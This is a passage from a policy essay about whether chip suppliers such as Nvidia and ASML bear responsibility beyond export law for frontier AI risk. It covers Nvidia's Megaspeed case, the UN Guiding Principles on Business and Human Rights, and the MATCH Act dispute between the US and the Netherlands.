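However, Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center reportedly linked to the same executive, and the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that they had originally gone to a customer in Malaysia (*NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*). At the hearing, Huang accepted that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China, but he blamed companies "down the road from our customers' customers' customers" (CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's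 Senate testimony today*). That distance may be a fair excuse in some cases, but it wouldn't apply to Megaspeed, which was Nvidia's own customer.

The table separates what the law required of Nvidia from what the company seems to have chosen. The last column is an interpretation of the rules, not a court's finding.

| Step | Date | Did the law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Provide records of sales to Megaspeed | Requested May 2025 | In effect, yes; exporters must keep such records, and officials can demand them |
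| Stop selling to Megaspeed | June 2025 | No public order required it, but the law forbids sales to a buyer the seller knows will divert the chips |
| Check whom foreign data centers serve | From November 19, 2026 | Yes |
| Apply the remote-access rule worldwide | Announced November 30, 2026 | Mostly, because the rule already covers data centers in every foreign country |
| Make some foreign clouds use a tracking tool | Announced November 30, 2026 | Apparently not |
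| Stop shipping H200 chips to China | By late November 2026 | No; Nvidia had licenses for some of these sales |

Nvidia had the most discretion in the case in the second row. Huang testified that some staff at a Megaspeed data center didn't want visiting Nvidia employees to examine the systems, and that this led to the ban. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, made the decision (Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). Huang had a personal relationship with the Megaspeed executive, which is a good reason for somebody else to decide about that customer. He said he learned of the ban later and didn't recall discussing it with the executive.

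Nvidia seems to have been right to stop selling to Megaspeed once it met resistance. It is less clear why it stopped only in June 2025. Huang said he had learned of government investigations into the company "sometime in 2024," and the public doesn't know everything Nvidia did in between. An investigation isn't proof of guilt, but learning of one gives a supplier a specific reason to inspect that customer, even without an official order.

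Representative Brian Mast, who questioned Huang in private two days before the Senate hearing, accused him of "willful blindness," according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). In law, that term requires deliberately avoiding knowledge. The public evidence doesn't show that Huang did this, and Nvidia's visit to the data center suggests he didn't. But a company can fail to ask enough questions without being willfully blind.

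Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, lets customers prove which chips they have and where the chips are. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 and will now require it for non-US "neoclouds," cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the new measures as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

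Nvidia announced the tracking requirement the day before Huang's first appearance in Congress, so it may have been trying to avoid stricter laws. Even so, the requirement and the end of H200 shipments show that Nvidia can go beyond its legal obligations when it wants to. It therefore can't claim that deciding who gets its chips is purely the government's job.

### A reckless lab in Texas

Even if Nvidia had caught every smuggler, an American lab could still buy 100,000 accelerators, install them in Texas and train a model with no safeguards. The lab wouldn't need an export license, because nobody would have exported anything.

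Under the new rule, a data center in Malaysia may need a license to give a Chinese company the computing power of about 750 H100s, even if the company only wants to design car parts. But export controls don't cover how OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 accelerators.

Export controls can still reduce the risk of catastrophe, because a reckless lab in a restricted country will find it harder to train a frontier model if it can't get enough chips. But whether a lab is Chinese or American doesn't determine how careful it is, so nationality is a poor substitute for checking how the lab trains its models.

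The remote-access rule makes one distinction based on use. A data center doesn't need the new license if it provides computing power to restricted companies only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, and the exporter reports the arrangement. So regulators can write rules based on how chips are used. They haven't written one based on whether a lab has tested its models, although they could.

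A supplier might answer that the elected government has chosen not to restrict training. President Trump revoked the order that made labs report their largest training runs, and he has promised not to slow the industry down. If this is the government's choice, perhaps Nvidia should respect it.

A government that allows a sale does not require it. US law lets Nvidia ask a reckless American lab for a safety audit before selling to it. Also, most of the people a catastrophe would harm live outside the United States and had no vote in choosing its government.

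### The UN principles

In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out what governments and companies should each do about abuses connected with business. They aren't a treaty, and nobody can sue a company for ignoring them. Principle 11 says that companies should respect human rights. The official commentary adds that this responsibility exists whether or not states meet their own obligations, and that it exists "over and above" compliance with national law.

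An ordinary case supports the point, which the commentary's authority doesn't prove. A factory owner in a country with no fire code still shouldn't lock the emergency exits, because the workers' interest in escaping a fire doesn't depend on the law.

Principle 13 distinguishes three ways a company can be involved in harm, and under Principle 19, how the company should respond depends on which one applies. The last column of the table is a suggestion about how the terms apply to AI.

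| Involvement | Meaning | Expected response | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's own activity does the harm | Stop, and help to repair the damage | A lab that trains recklessly |
| Contributing | Its own activity helps or encourages somebody else to do harm | Stop contributing, use leverage to reduce any remaining harm, and help to repair the damage | A cloud operator that keeps hosting a run after good evidence that it is reckless |
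| Directly linked | A business relationship connects its product or service to the harm, but it hasn't contributed | Use leverage to prevent or reduce the harm | ASML, through ordinary sales to TSMC |

"Contributing" is narrower here than in Lepora and Goodin's account, under which ASML contributes to any run that uses chips made with its machines. But a company can be "directly linked" to a harm without a direct sale, because a business relationship can include other companies in the value chain. A 2012 guide from the UN human rights office gives the example of hospitals using medical scans to identify female fetuses, so that parents who want boys can abort them. The scanner's manufacturer hasn't chosen this use, but its product connects it to the harm.

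A supplier can also move from one category to another. In 2017 the UN human rights office advised that a bank that knows about a client's abuses and takes no reasonable steps to address them may eventually count as contributing to them. The same reasoning would apply to a chip company that kept supplying a reckless lab and never raised the problem with it.

Under Principle 19, leverage is the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm. A company that has leverage should use it, and one that lacks it should look for ways to get more, such as working with others. If that fails, the company should consider ending the relationship, but also what harm that would do. Cutting off TSMC would hurt too many other people, so under the principles ASML should probably ask for safeguards instead. Nvidia should probably do more under them, because it can set conditions for a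 particular buyer.

The principles cover potential harm as well as actual harm, so they can apply to a small chance of catastrophe even if they were meant for abuses such as forced labor, where the victims are already suffering. Under the principles, severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone could put it right. A global catastrophe would be extremely severe by all three standards. The principles don't establish how likely a catastrophe is, so someone who thinks the risk from frontier training is negligible can accept all of them and still conclude that the suppliers need to do very little.

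### When governments disagree

Obeying the law is also incomplete advice for a company that answers to two governments. US senators from both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. It would give American diplomats 150 days, and in some cases up to 90 more, to persuade allies to match US restrictions on chipmaking equipment. If they failed and further delay would seriously harm US security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict some foreign companies' equipment. ASML would then need American licenses to repair or update machines at designated Chinese factories, and the department would normally refuse them.

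The United States can try to curb ASML's exports because it claims authority over some foreign products made with American technology. The Dutch government called the US bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. On December 2, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise." The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," according to Global Times. IO+ reports that the Dutch would rather decide on licenses case by case.

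The bill had not become law by December 3, but its sponsors were trying to attach it to the annual defense bill. ASML has less revenue at stake in the dispute than it once did. China accounted for 29.1 percent of the company's sales in 2025, according to its annual report (IO+ gives 33 percent), and ASML expects about 20 percent in 2026.

If the bill passed and Dutch law didn't change, ASML could obey both governments by doing what the stricter one demanded. The Netherlands may allow ASML to service a machine in Shanghai, but doesn't require it to. ASML might still break contracts with its Chinese customers, and IO+ warns that the company could face legal trouble under China's rules against complying with foreign restrictions.

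The EU could turn this difference into a conflict. Its 1996 "blocking statute" forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. The statute doesn't list the MATCH Act, but France's trade minister has said that "all European Union instruments remain available." In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's highest court held that a company can violate the statute even without an order from an American official, and that judges must consider whether enforcing the statute would hurt the company disproportionately. A company can ask the European Commission for an exemption, and ASML should do so before it breaks either law.

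If ASML still had to choose, the Dutch government would have the better general claim to its obedience, because ASML is a Dutch company and Dutch voters can change Dutch law. But ASML shouldn't decide on jurisdiction alone, and still less on which law is more profitable to follow. It should also consider what the servicing would make possible. There is little moral reason to let a machine that makes car chips break down. But if ASML had good evidence that a machine was making accelerators for a reckless lab, it should stop servicing that machine, even if both governments allowed the servicing.

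The same standard would have to apply to machines in Taiwan that make chips for American labs. The MATCH Act wouldn't cover those machines, and neither the US nor the Dutch government currently asks ASML to find out anything about how those labs train their models.
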